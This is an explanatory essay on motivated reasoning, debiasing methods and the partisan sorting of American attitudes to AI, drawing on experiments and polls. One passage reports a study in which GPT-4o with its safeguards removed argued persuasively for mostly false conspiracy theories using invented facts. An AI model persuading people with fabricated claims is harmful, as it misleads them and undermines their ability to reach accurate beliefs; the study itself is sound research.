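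Baron and Jost raise a second, more fundamental objection in the published version of *False Equivalence*. They argue that the behaviour in these studies is not irrational, and that it makes no sense to talk about bias without a standard of accuracy and consistency. For example, a doctor may give a trial a lower rating if it finds a homeopathic remedy effective, and a homeopath may do the same if it finds the remedy useless. Researchers running a matched experiment could find the same bias in both, although the doctor has much better grounds for her doubts. Baron and Jost think the wider evidence suggests that good habits of thought are more common among American liberals than conservatives.

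Ditto and his co-authors answer that under Bayes' rule, a reader's prior belief can affect her final opinion, but the rule does not require her to judge the quality of the evidence by whether it agrees with her. They give three examples that they find hard to call rational. People accept an ambiguous ballot mark as a vote for their own candidate but not for the opponent. They think a dirty campaign trick is worse when the other party uses it. And people who oppose a protest's cause are quicker to say that the protesters in a video are intimidating others.

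The second and third examples are good, but the first is not, because the ballot experiment's correlation in the meta-analysis is only 0.04, which could easily be chance. The examples concern fairness between people, where it is easier to say what an unbiased judge would do. A reader might reasonably use her beliefs about deterrence to judge the likely quality of a study on it, but supporting a candidate gives her no information about what a mark on a ballot means.

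Ditto and his co-authors also asked 401 people recruited online about four patterns of judgment, such as rating a study's methods more favourably when its result suits one's politics. More than 90% called each pattern biased, and liberals and conservatives agreed. The survey shows that the researchers were using "biased" in its ordinary sense. It is weak evidence that the behaviour is irrational, because most people can be wrong about what good reasoning requires, as they are on Wason's card puzzle.

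In 27 of the 51 studies, researchers kept a policy or action the same and varied who supported or performed it. Ditto and his co-authors concede that following a party one usually agrees with can be a sensible shortcut. That shortcut can't explain the whole result, because the bias was nearly as large in the 24 studies that varied the information itself (0.236, compared with 0.251 in the other 27).

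They also deny that more accurate beliefs would show that a group is less biased. Liberals might be right more often because they judge evidence more fairly, or because they have better news sources, even if they judge what they read as unfairly as conservatives do. This argument rebuts the claim that accuracy proves fairness, but it doesn't address the case of the doctor, who may be justified in discounting a trial that the homeopath is not justified in accepting. The meta-analysis is good evidence that the two sides behave alike in these experiments, but it doesn't show whether they have equally good reasons.

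### Whether scientists do better

Baron and Jost end the 2018 draft of their paper by suggesting that academics may be mostly liberal because liberalism now fits academic standards better than conservatism does. Those standards include judging a study by its methods. Several experiments have tested whether scientists do this when they dislike the result.

In one of the earliest studies, published in 1977, Michael Mahoney asked 75 journal reviewers to assess manuscripts that described the same procedure but reported different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results contradicted their own theoretical views. They also agreed poorly with one another, so whether a manuscript was accepted would have depended a good deal on who reviewed it.

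Jonathan Koehler reported two experiments in 1993, one with science graduate students and the other with researchers on opposite sides of the dispute about extrasensory perception. Both groups rated studies more highly when the results agreed with their beliefs. The difference was larger for ratings of a study's overall quality than for ratings of specific points, such as how it randomly assigned participants. Koehler thought the pattern might be defensible, for Bayesian reasons like those Baron and Jost later gave.

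Scientists' politics can affect their judgment too. Ditto and his co-authors cite a 1975 experiment in which liberal psychologists rated a manuscript as better and more publishable when its results reflected well on a left-wing group. In a 1985 study, ethics committees were less likely to approve a research proposal about discrimination against white men than one about discrimination against ethnic minorities. Both results are decades old, and an ethics committee may have reasons unrelated to research quality for treating two proposals differently.

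A biased reviewer may still change her mind when the evidence is strong enough. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, tested this with 1,096 psychologists. They first read summaries of published findings from 27 studies that other teams were about to replicate in large projects involving many laboratories. They estimated how large each effect was and how likely it was to be more than trivial. Between a year and 18 months later, they read the replication results and gave new estimates.

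McDiarmid used each psychologist's first answers to calculate how far a perfect Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would have moved. The psychologists moved a long way in the right direction, but not far enough. For example, someone who is 80% sure of an effect (odds of 4 to 1) and reads a failed replication with a likelihood ratio of 1/16 should drop to 20%. If she treats the ratio as 1/4, she drops only to 50%.

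The shortfall appeared both when confidence should have fallen and when it should have risen. This looks more like a general tendency to stick to a first impression than simply an effort to protect published findings, which should have made psychologists slow to give up an effect but quick to accept support for it. Motivated reasoning is still possible, because some psychologists may have wanted an effect to be real and others may have wanted it to fail. They may also have had good reasons to change their confidence less than the calculation required. McDiarmid points out that a psychologist might know of other evidence for an effect, or think that the replication differed importantly from the original.

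### Objections to offensive findings

Results can be unwelcome because they seem immoral, not only because they contradict a theory or a party. *Morally offensive scientific findings activate cognitive chicanery* (Clark, Kerry and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 7,040 participants, who read research summaries that differed only in their conclusions. One summary described a survey of 1,278 people and concluded either that liberals were less willing than conservatives to change their beliefs when the evidence went against them, or the reverse.

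Across the experiments, offended participants were more likely to say that they couldn't understand the summary or that data could not answer the question. They also agreed more with complaints that contradict each other, such as that the sample was too small and that personal anecdotes are more informative than data, or that the findings were both preposterous and old news. Clark and colleagues conclude that people who want to dismiss a finding will use whatever objection is available. This resembles the repeated objections in Edwards and Smith's experiment, except that these objections conflict with each other. But higher average agreement with two contradictory complaints doesn't show that the same person believes both.

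In the first experiment, with 397 people recruited online, those who found a summary offensive were much more likely to say that the question was unsuitable for research, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.70 across three summaries. But offence had little consistent relationship with confusion, and for a summary about diversity programmes, the more offended readers were slightly less confused.

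People who wanted to keep a summary out of a conference reported more confusion, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.50. But two of the three questions used to measure this wish asked whether the summary was too unclear to present or too hard for others to understand. Someone who honestly found the writing confusing would have scored high on both measures without wanting to suppress anything.

These participants were not chosen for being scientists, but Clark and colleagues cite earlier surveys that suggest a similar pattern among academics. Psychology professors who most wanted to discourage research into certain taboo conclusions also tended to think those conclusions were false. Their wish to discourage the research may have made them doubt the conclusions, or they may have doubted the conclusions first and seen little point in research that could do harm by promoting a falsehood.

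### Judging two opposed camps

A Democrat who shows that Republicans rate studies unfairly has learned nothing about how fairly Democrats rate them, though people often treat an opponent's bias as a point in their own favour. The results of the 51 experiments should make her suspect that her own side does much the same. Scientists on opposite sides of a dispute are not exempt either, as Koehler's study of researchers on extrasensory perception illustrates.

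Two camps can be equally biased without being equally wrong. Suppose ten good studies test a claim that happens to be true. Seven support it, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, and three count against it, each with a ratio of 1/3. Someone who starts at even odds and weighs all ten fairly will reach odds of 81 to 1 in favor of the claim, a probability of about 99%.

Now suppose two camps also start at even odds, but each treats a study it dislikes as only half as strong, so 3 becomes 1.5 and 1/3 becomes 2/3. The camp that likes the claim ends up more than 99.8% sure of it, which is slightly too confident. The camp that dislikes it ends up at 39%. An experiment that asked both camps to rate matched studies could find the same bias in each, even though the camp that likes the claim is within about a percentage point of the right answer and the other is 60 points away. If the evidence had leaned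 the other way, their positions would be reversed, so an outsider who wants to know which camp is closer to the truth has to look at the ten studies.

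## What reduces biased evaluation

Telling people to judge evidence fairly does little good if they think they are already doing so. Taber and Lodge's students favoured their own side despite repeated instructions to be objective. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, found that a more specific instruction worked better. Other researchers have since tried paying people to be accurate, making them feel less threatened, training them, hiding results from them and giving them stronger evidence.

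### Asking how one would judge the opposite result

Lord, Lepper and Preston repeated the 1979 death penalty study with new instructions. *Improving Lawyers’ Judgment* (2015), a law review article about training mediators, describes three groups, each with 20 supporters and 20 opponents of the death penalty. Everyone read summaries of two studies with opposite results. The first group got no special instructions. The researchers told the second group to be as objective and unbiased as possible, much as a judge instructs a jury. They told the third group to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same high or low rating if "exactly the same study" had come out the other way.

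The first group's views polarized, as in 1979, and the second group's views polarized just as much. The third group polarized significantly less.

Asking whether they would have made the same criticism if a study had found the opposite may help people because it gives them something definite to check. For example, a supporter of the death penalty might object that a study finding no deterrent effect compared the wrong pairs of neighbouring states. He may be right, but if he asks himself whether he would have objected had the study found a deterrent effect, he may realize that he would not have noticed the choice of states.

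He can then either drop the objection or apply it to both studies. In the earlier example, a supporter who discounted only the study he disliked went from 80% sure of deterrence to 89%. If he drops the objection, the two studies have likelihood ratios of 3 and 1/3. If he doubts both equally, the ratios are 1.5 and 2/3. Each pair multiplies to 1, so he stays at 80% in both cases.

A desire to please the researchers probably doesn't explain the result, because the plain instruction to be unbiased made it even more obvious what they wanted, and it did not work. A harder objection to answer is that people might have inferred from the question what a fair answer looks like, and given the two studies similar ratings without thinking any differently about them. Lord and colleagues partly addressed this with a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. Across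 the two experiments, they prompted people with explicit instructions and with materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Again, considering the opposite reduced bias more than trying to be fair did.

### Later tests with suspects, lawsuits and lawyers

The closest replication had mixed results. In a 2001 dissertation described in *Improving Lawyers’ Judgment*, Daniel Laughlin found that the instruction had statistically significant effects on views about technology in education but not on views about capital punishment.

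In a 2009 study by Barbara O'Brien, students read a police file about a shooting. The first half contained weak evidence against a man named Bill Briggs, and the second half raised substantial doubts about his guilt. After the first half, some students had to name the most likely culprit and explain their choice. When they had read the whole file, these students remembered the facts as more consistent with Briggs's guilt than other students did, and suggested more lines of investigation focused on him. Students who also had to explain why their suspect might be innocent were no more biased than those who had never named one. But none of the students had a stake in whether Briggs was guilty.

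Linda Babcock and colleagues (1997) tested a way to reduce bias in negotiation, where people have a stake in the outcome. They gave 98 business students the file of a real motorcycle accident case in which the plaintiff had asked for $100,000. The students took the plaintiff's or the defendant's side, predicted what the judge had awarded and tried to settle. Before negotiating, some read that people in their position tend to overrate their own case, and listed the weaknesses in theirs. In the comparison group, the two sides' predictions differed by more than $20,000 on average, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. Among those who had listed weaknesses, the predictions differed by less than $5,000, and 4% of pairs failed to settle.

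A study of 481 trial lawyers did not find a similar benefit. The lawyers chose a case they were working on, set a minimum goal and estimated their chance of achieving it. Half of them first listed reasons why they might fail, but their estimates were not significantly more accurate than the others' when compared with the actual outcomes. The researchers suggested that people resist such instructions more when they care about a real case. But the other lawyers also listed reasons for failure after making their estimates, so the study tested little more than the order of the questions. The business students had also read an explicit warning about bias, which may have produced much of the benefit in their study.

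Considering the opposite may also work by making people generally less certain. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* discusses two ways this could happen. People may split the difference between two possible answers, or they may feel more uncertain and choose something in the middle. Either would reduce bias in an experiment with balanced evidence, where the middle is about right. If the evidence strongly favours one side, moving towards the middle could take people further from the truth.

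Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, proposed that people don't need to consider the exact opposite, because thinking about any plausible alternative leads them to imagine others. This would make the method easier to use on questions with more than two answers. But *Improving Lawyers' Judgment* cites experiments in which people became more biased when they had to think of as many as ten alternative outcomes and found it difficult.

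Considering the opposite can have a small effect even when nobody's identity is at stake. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* tested this method on anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. After seeing a high number, people who considered the opposite put their chance of using the same supplier again at 68%, compared with 74% for those who did not. They also gave lower ratings for cost, but not for service.

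### Fair scrutiny, accurate belief and agreement

Babcock's study of business students measured whether the two sides came closer together, while the study of trial lawyers measured whether predictions came true. If both sides in the motorcycle case had predicted an award of $60,000, they would have agreed and probably settled, but both would have been wrong, because the judge had awarded $30,560. Neither study directly measured whether people scrutinized the two sides' evidence equally.

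An intervention can make people judge evidence more fairly, hold more accurate beliefs or agree more, without doing all three. For example, a supporter and an opponent of the death penalty can both weigh two balanced studies fairly and still disagree as much as before.

Equal scrutiny can leave people less accurate than they could be. In the earlier example of ten studies, seven of which supported a true claim, a fair reader ended up about 99% sure of the claim, and the camp that disliked it ended up 39% sure. Suppose an intervention persuades both camps to discount all ten studies, so that a likelihood ratio of 3 becomes 1.5 and 1/3 becomes 2/3. Both camps then end up about 84% sure, or odds of about 5 to 1. They agree, but they are less sure than the evidence warrants. The camp that disliked the claim is still much more accurate than it was before the intervention.

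The outcome that matters depends on the purpose. A mediator may be satisfied with agreement, while a journal editor wants reviewers to apply the same standard to every paper. Structured debate might help AI forecasters understand why they disagree, even if none of them changes their forecast.

### Paying people to be right

Paying people for correct answers gives them a reason to want the correct answer, or at least to report it. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), the political scientist John Bullock and colleagues asked Americans factual questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently. Small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties by more than half. In one experiment, the gap fell by about 80% when people could also earn a smaller amount for admitting that they didn't know.

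A Republican who knows that unemployment fell under a Democratic president may say that it rose, because he enjoys criticizing the president and loses nothing by answering wrongly. Paying him for correct answers gives him a reason to say what he believes. His belief was accurate all along, so the payment has not reduced any bias in how he judges evidence. Paying for "don't know" answers as well has an additional effect, which suggests that many other people had no firm belief and were guessing in their party's favour.

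Payment also affects judgements of new information. In four experiments reported in 2023, Steve Rathje and colleagues asked 3,364 Americans to judge whether political headlines were true. Paying for correct answers reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mainly because people became more willing to accept true headlines that suited the other party. Some of them may have thought harder, and others may have stopped pretending to disbelieve. Researchers could test this by offering some participants the money only after they had finished reading. If the late offer reduced bias just as much, its effect could not have come from changing how they read.

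The bias that remains when people are paid for accuracy is probably sincere, at least in part. Thaler's participants could earn a bonus for accurate answers and still trusted welcome messages nine percentage points more than unwelcome ones. Paying people also does not teach them a method they lack, which may be why it does not seem to help with Wason's card puzzle. Outside experiments, people are rarely paid for judging a study correctly, and there is no obvious reason for the effect of payment to last once it stops.

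### Making unwelcome evidence less threatening

If people reject evidence because it threatens their view of themselves, they may judge it more fairly after thinking about something else they are proud of, which psychologists call self-affirmation. In Reed and Aspinwall's caffeine experiment, frequent caffeine drinkers were more open to evidence of risk after recalling their acts of kindness.

Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Claude Steele tested whether self-affirmation reduces bias about political beliefs in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (2000). In two experiments, people who had affirmed another source of self-worth were more persuaded by evidence against their views on capital punishment. In a third, on abortion, people who had done so were more critical of someone who argued for their own side and less confident in their own view. The abortion result counts against the possibility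 that self-affirmation simply makes people agree more readily with anything they read.

In *Self-affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (2022), Benjamin Lyons and colleagues brought together later political experiments by separate research teams. The teams had used different self-affirmation tasks and measured outcomes including policy attitudes, factual beliefs and belief in conspiracy theories, and they consistently found little effect. This evidence is much broader than the three original experiments, so self-affirmation is not a dependable way to reduce political bias.

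The caffeine result could still be right, because bad news about one's own health is a direct threat. Someone reading about tax policy may not feel threatened, or may mainly worry about disagreeing with friends, which self-affirmation would not make less awkward.

### Having to explain a judgement to a stranger

In the accountability studies Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgements thought more carefully. Their expectations about the audience also mattered. In a 1983 experiment, Tetlock asked people for their thoughts on affirmative action, capital punishment and defence spending. Some expected to discuss their views with a liberal, some with a conservative and some with someone whose politics they didn't know. Others expected their answers to stay confidential.

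People who knew their audience's views shifted their own stated views towards them. Those who did not know gave more complex answers that acknowledged competing considerations. They could not tell which answer would please their listener, so they had reason to anticipate objections from either side.

A similar method made college football fans less overconfident in their predictions. *Improving Lawyers’ Judgment* describes a 2002 study in which fans predicted their team's results and had to justify their predictions to people whose loyalties they didn't know. Fans often hear rivals criticize their team, so they may have already known the objections and needed only a reason to think about them.

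In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. Before forming an opinion, people have to know that they will be held accountable, and they should think that the audience is well informed and cares about both accuracy and how they reached their judgement. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to put the extra effort into defending what they said, a danger Kunda had raised.

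More complex thinking is not always more accurate. People who have to justify a prediction sometimes give weight to irrelevant details, perhaps because they want to show they considered everything. A reviewer who expects to explain her decision may therefore list more strengths and weaknesses of a paper without getting better at telling which ones matter.

### Training people to notice bias

Training aims to give people a skill they can use later without reminders. Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested this in *Debiasing Decisions* (2015). Some participants played a computer game in which they made biased judgements and then got feedback and explanations, while others watched an instructional video. The first experiment covered three biases, including confirmation bias, and the second covered three others, including anchoring.

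A single session of the game reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% when measured two or more months later. The video reduced bias by at least 19% at both times. These results are unusually good evidence that a debiasing effect can last. The game may have had a larger effect because it showed people their own mistakes.

The main doubt is whether the training would help someone judge an argument about abortion. The tests of confirmation bias mostly measured how people choose evidence to test a hypothesis, as in Wason's 2-4-6 puzzle. A person can learn to look for exceptions to a rule about numbers and still fail to look for flaws in her own party's statistics. In a 2019 study by Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues, graduate students who had already been trained were less likely to choose a poor solution in an unannounced business case than those still waiting for the training.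 They were not reminded of the training, which is encouraging, but they had no political loyalty to any of the solutions.

### Judging the method before seeing the result

People who don't know a study's result can't judge its methods more harshly because they dislike the result. In the experiment by Celniker and Ditto described earlier, some participants rated a study's methods without knowing its result. Journal reviewers do the same under a publishing system called registered reports. They assess the question and the planned methods before the researchers collect any data, and the journal agrees in advance to publish the study whatever the result.

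In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. This suggests that ordinary publishing leaves out many studies with disappointing results. But researchers also write up such studies less often, and may use registered reports for riskier ideas, so the difference does not measure how biased reviewers are.

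Hiding results works better than asking people to ignore them, because it does not depend on their knowing when they are biased. But a reviewer may still guess what a study will find from its authors or its question. Once she learns the result, she may also decide that the method she approved was unsuitable. A written record of her first rating makes such a change easier to spot, though a surprising result can also be a good reason to check again for a mistake.

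Most people first learn about a study from a headline that gives the result, so they cannot use this method without help. The nearest substitute is the question Lord, Lepper and Preston gave their third group.

### Giving conspiracy believers better evidence

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, thought that earlier corrections might have failed to persuade conspiracy believers, who have a reputation for ignoring evidence, because the corrections did not address each person's own reasons. A language model can address those reasons because it has information about many theories and can respond to whatever a person brings up.

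Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. An AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, summarized the theory in a sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The researchers had instructed the model to argue against the theory with some participants and discuss a neutral topic with the others. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

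In the first experiment, arguing against the theory reduced belief by 16.8 points more than the neutral conversation did. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. The researchers followed up with participants in the first experiment after ten days and two months, and found no significant return to their earlier beliefs. If the 14% who did not complete the follow-up had fully returned to their original beliefs, the estimated effect would still have been 12.7 points.

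The effect was smaller but still present, at 5.8 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview. In the first experiment, 27% of those who heard arguments against their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the others. Nearly three quarters of the first group still thought the theory at least as likely true as false. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist quoted in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, compares a conspiracy theory to junk food that leaves a person hungry, and argues that the psychological needs behind such beliefs remain.

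### Why the conversations work

The first experiments left several explanations open. People might have trusted the AI because it seemed neutral, enjoyed a polite conversation, or given in to the sheer number of words. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Their first study included 1,290 believers, and the table shows the average fall in belief for six of its eight groups.

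| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Similar to the 2024 version | 10.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Researchers present it as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI aims to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI gives much shorter replies | 13.8 |
| AI avoids evidence and reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly less effective. The AI still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The instruction also removed sources and reasoned rebuttals, so the experiment doesn't show whether facts, sources or rebuttals matter most. The study could reliably detect only large differences, of about six or seven points, so neutrality or politeness might still have a small effect.

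In a second study of 903 people, a single message tailored to the participant's theory reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for an unrelated conversation. After adjusting for people's earlier beliefs, the researchers estimated that the single message had 79% of the full conversation's effect (range 58% to 101%). Conversation may help somewhat, but most of the benefit seems to come from giving people a relevant answer.

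In a preregistered experiment with 955 participants, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*) found that conversations with an AI also reduced conspiracy beliefs when people thought they were talking to a human expert. When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments, they found a larger effect among people who trusted AI more, but even those with low trust became about 11 points less sure of their conspiracy beliefs.

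They conclude that the results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of motivated reasoning, in which believers cannot respond to evidence. The results are good evidence against that version, but they do not show that believers scrutinize evidence fairly, because nobody compared how the same people treated equally good arguments for and against their theory. In the first study, belief in the standard version fell from 80.5 to 69.6. If we treat these averages as one person's probabilities, she responded as if the conversation had a likelihood ratio of about 1/1.8. That is a weak response to a dozen relevant facts, if she believed them. She may have been biased, or she may have reasonably doubted facts she could not check during a short conversation.

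### When little is known, and when the AI lies

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, also tested the conversations on newer theories. They recruited 472 people in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and 1,042 after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both cases, the conversations lowered belief in people's own theories by about 7 points more than an unrelated conversation did. They lowered it by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a list of known facts did.

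Almost nothing was known about the motives of the man who shot at Trump, so the AI relied less on facts and more on advising people to wait for evidence. This may have made their beliefs more reasonable, but it did not increase their trust in the official explanation. Two months later, after another apparent attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked to the AI about the first one were less likely to think the truth about the second would stay hidden. A follow-up to the Kirk experiment, however, found no significant effect on beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan, though people who had talked to the AI believed general conspiracy claims slightly less.

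Conversations can also make people less accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. They first used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. On average, participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than those against it, although a fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

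The standard version of GPT-4o was about equally persuasive when arguing for a theory and against one. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, arguing for a theory raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11.0. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories. After the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start.

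These participants began near the middle of the scale, so they had less to defend than committed believers. Their results still show why a change in belief is a poor measure of better judgement. Someone can read an argument with an open mind and end up further from the truth because its facts are invented. The conversations in 2024 made people more accurate mainly because the AI had good evidence and was arguing against claims that were mostly false.

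### How the interventions compare

| Intervention | Strength of evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Asking how one would judge the opposite result | Moderate. It beat instructions to be fair in two experiments, but later results are mixed. | People may just move towards the middle. |
| Paying for correct answers | Good for reducing partisan answers, weaker for changing how people judge evidence. | Some people may only be reporting what they already believed. |
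| Self-affirmation | Weak for politics. Early experiments worked, but several later teams found little effect. | It may help only when evidence threatens someone personally. |
| Accountability to an audience of unknown views | Moderate for more careful thinking. | It can make people more defensive if they have already taken a position. |
| Training games and videos | Moderate. Effects lasted at least two months. | Researchers have mostly tested them on problems without political stakes. |
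| Judging methods before seeing results | Strong for the first rating, because the result cannot influence it. | Readers usually learn the result first. |
| AI conversations that supply evidence | Strong for changing conspiracy beliefs, with effects lasting two months in one experiment. | An AI that lies can be just as persuasive. |

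## Whether American attitudes to AI are being sorted by party

Some ways of reducing bias work less well on political subjects, so bias may become harder to reduce once an issue divides the parties. AI may be starting to divide them in the United States. Polls up to autumn 2026 show some sorting, in which opinions come to line up with party or cultural identity, but only on certain questions. Democrats are now much more likely than Republicans to say that AI is developing too fast, while similar shares of both parties think AI is risky and want people to keep control of it.

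If opinions about AI are sorting by party, the gap between the parties should grow. Most of the change should come from liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans, who have the clearest political commitments. People's answers about AI should also increasingly match their answers on subjects that already divide the parties, such as the environment.

Attitudes can sort by party even if the overall share of Americans who worry about AI stays the same. Suppose the parties are the same size and half of each worries about AI. If every worried Republican stopped worrying and every unworried Democrat started, opinion would be completely sorted by party, but the same number of people would be worried as before.

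### Pew's surveys since 2021

The most useful series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks whether AI's growing use in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

| | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
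|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 | Republicans +14 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 | Republicans +14 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 | Republicans +13 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 | Republicans +9 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 | Democrats +1 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 | Democrats +7 |

Between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, concern about AI rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, which resembles Coppock's persuasion in parallel. Since then, concern has fallen by 10 points among Republicans and risen by 10 among Democrats, and the national figure is back at its 2023 level.

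The gap in 2026 was only half as large as in 2021, so comparing the first and last surveys without considering which party was ahead would suggest that the parties had moved closer together. The case for sorting therefore depends more on who changed their minds than on the size of the gap. Concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026 among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, a relative shift of 32 points in three years. Moderates in both parties did not change significantly.

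Republicans became less concerned about AI from 2023 to 2026, but few became mainly excited about it. The share who felt equally concerned and excited rose from 31% to 40%, while the share who were mainly excited rose only from 9% to 10%. Among Democrats, 9% were mainly excited.

People changing party, rather than changing their minds about AI, may explain some of the shift but is unlikely to explain most of it. If no Republicans had changed their minds, the party would have had to lose about 20 of every 100 supporters, all of them concerned about AI, for the share concerned to fall from 59% to 49%. The division between liberals and moderates is harder to interpret, because a Democrat who becomes suspicious of technology companies may also start calling herself a liberal.

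### How the question changes the party gap

Other polls give very different pictures of how far the parties disagree. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026) cover how risky people think AI is. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) covers how people expect AI to affect the country, and Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* covers threats to humanity. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 adults about data centres, which house the computers that AI systems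 run on.

| Percentage who say that | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85 | 84 | University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60 | 53 | Cobb County Courier |
| AI will have a negative effect on the country | 45 | 38 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 75 | 68 | Pew Research Center |
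| AI is developing too fast | 76 | 54 | Labow |
| They oppose data centres in their community | 76 | 52 | Talking Points Memo |
| AI's risks are very serious | 53 | 29 | YouGov |

The first and last rows are both about risk, but the gap between the parties is one point in the first and 24 in the last. The Wisconsin figure includes everyone who thinks AI is at least somewhat risky, while YouGov's includes only people who call the risks very serious. Nearly everyone can agree that a risk exists and still disagree about how serious it is. The polls also used different samples and wording, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. A writer who wanted to show that the parties agree, or that they disagree, could find a poll to support the claim.

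People's answers to policy questions also depend on what the questions offer them. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. The researchers in the Cobb County Courier article found no partisan divide on strict government regulation, which 58% of respondents favoured overall. They had expected a divide because the parties usually disagree about regulating business.

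Slowing AI development is less popular when people have to consider falling behind other countries. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, including majorities in every group. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes a Politico poll from September 2026 in which people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to stress keeping a lead over other countries. The two results are compatible because Fox's question allowed people to support caution without saying how much of a lead they would give up for it.

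The same Politico poll found that 63% of people saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which only 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely. A person who puts the chance at 10% could reasonably call it a real possibility but not likely. In Jain's poll, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, so many people may not have thought much about the opinions they give pollsters, and those opinions could still change quickly.

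### Links to the environment, growth and China

Some of the largest party gaps on AI involve subjects that divided Americans before AI became prominent. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were more likely than Democrats to want AI policy to prioritize economic growth and competition with countries like China, while Democrats were more likely to want it to minimize environmental harm.

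EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* found that Democrats were 13 points more concerned than Republicans about AI's environmental impact, the smallest party gap for any industry in the poll. If AI were simply becoming another environmental issue, the gap would probably be wider.

People oppose data centres for several reasons. When asked to explain their opposition, 28% of respondents in research described in Talking Points Memo mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and other utilities. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Someone can therefore oppose a data centre because of its noise and water use without having a view on whether advanced AI is dangerous.

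In the November 2026 elections, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Talking Points Memo. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) reports that 21 of these were in Ohio and that some only required approval or changed zoning rules. The votes show that opposition was widespread where the measures appeared, but so many could not have passed without the support of many Republicans in conservative areas, so the results are poor evidence of sorting by party.

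The survey gives somewhat better evidence. People who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and background. But opposing data centres could have led people to favour Democrats, or the reverse. The survey also took place in August, so it can't show whether the autumn campaign pushed the parties' supporters further apart.

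PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes research in which people's views on how to deal with AI's effects on jobs lined up with their existing political preferences. This suggests alignment, but to show that it has grown, researchers would have to ask the same people about AI and other divisive subjects over several years. If answers about AI became easier to predict from answers about climate change, that would be much stronger evidence of sorting than a partisan gap on one question.

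### Whether cultural values explain the reversal

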